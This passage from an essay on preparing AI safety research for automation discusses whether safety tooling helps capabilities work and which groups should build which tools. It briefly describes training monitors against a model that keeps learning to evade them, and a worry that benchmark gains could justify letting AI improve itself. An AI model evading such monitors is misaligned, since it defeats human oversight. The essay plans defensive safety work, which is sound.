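On the other hand, capabilities teams at the leading companies already have their own general tools, so a small safety group is unlikely to add much to them. The effect is hard to check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, since it is mostly benchmark scores. They propose measures to track this and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace. Until companies publish such figures, a team can only judge by who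 is likely to use its tool. If capabilities research will speed up first whatever safety researchers do, they also have a reason to build specialised safety tools quickly.

#### Automating the easy parts could be dangerous

Another commenter replying to Hobbhahn worried that automating experiments but not the theory behind them might make laboratories feel safe enough to let AI improve itself, even if they had no well-founded reason to think their methods would still work on far more capable systems. The commenter was particularly worried about automated interpretability, though they also saw important benefits in it.

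Better tools for scored research could well have this effect. A company that can show steady improvement on a hundred safety benchmarks will find it easier to justify going ahead, even if the benchmarks miss the main danger. The tools are still worth having, because without them the company would go ahead with less information. But this risk is a reason to spend some of the preparation on the questions that agents can't yet answer, including what evidence would be enough to stop a release.

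### Who should build what

Only AI companies can prepare for a new model before its release, because they have the model, the computing power and the records of how staff use it. Hobbhahn guesses that most developers already have a process that turns each new frontier model into a smaller, cheaper one as soon as training finishes. He wants similar processes for safety work. Companies should also decide in advance who gets computing power for safety experiments.

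Government institutes and well-funded non-profits are better placed to build what many teams need but none would build alone, such as realistic test environments. In 2025, Hobbhahn considered the lack of varied, lifelike environments the biggest obstacle to building good monitors, because people mostly tested monitors in narrow settings where misbehaviour was too easy to catch. With enough environments, developers could train a monitor against a model that keeps learning to evade it. He thought developers could spend more than a million dollars on this and see the monitor improve steadily.

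He also asks which safety method could turn a billion dollars of computing power into a predictable gain in safety. On a smaller scale, funders could ask anyone who wants to build a large tool for evidence that its results improve as spending doubles. Such a tool would become more useful as agents get cheaper, unlike most scaffolding, which loses its usefulness as agents improve.

Small teams should mostly build things that take days. For example, a team can write down failed experiments, protect its scoring code and keep a few finished studies with known answers for testing each new model. None of these depends much on what the next model is like. Before building something that would take months, a team should find other teams that would use it and check that the slow part is work a better model couldn't do.

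Researchers who mainly run experiments have the strongest reason to postpone large projects, provided nobody needs the results soon. They can write down the question and the evidence that would settle it, then work on something that needs more judgement. Researchers working on what honesty means, on threats from future models or on how to combine uncertain evidence have much less reason to wait, because their work is likely to be the last that agents can help with.
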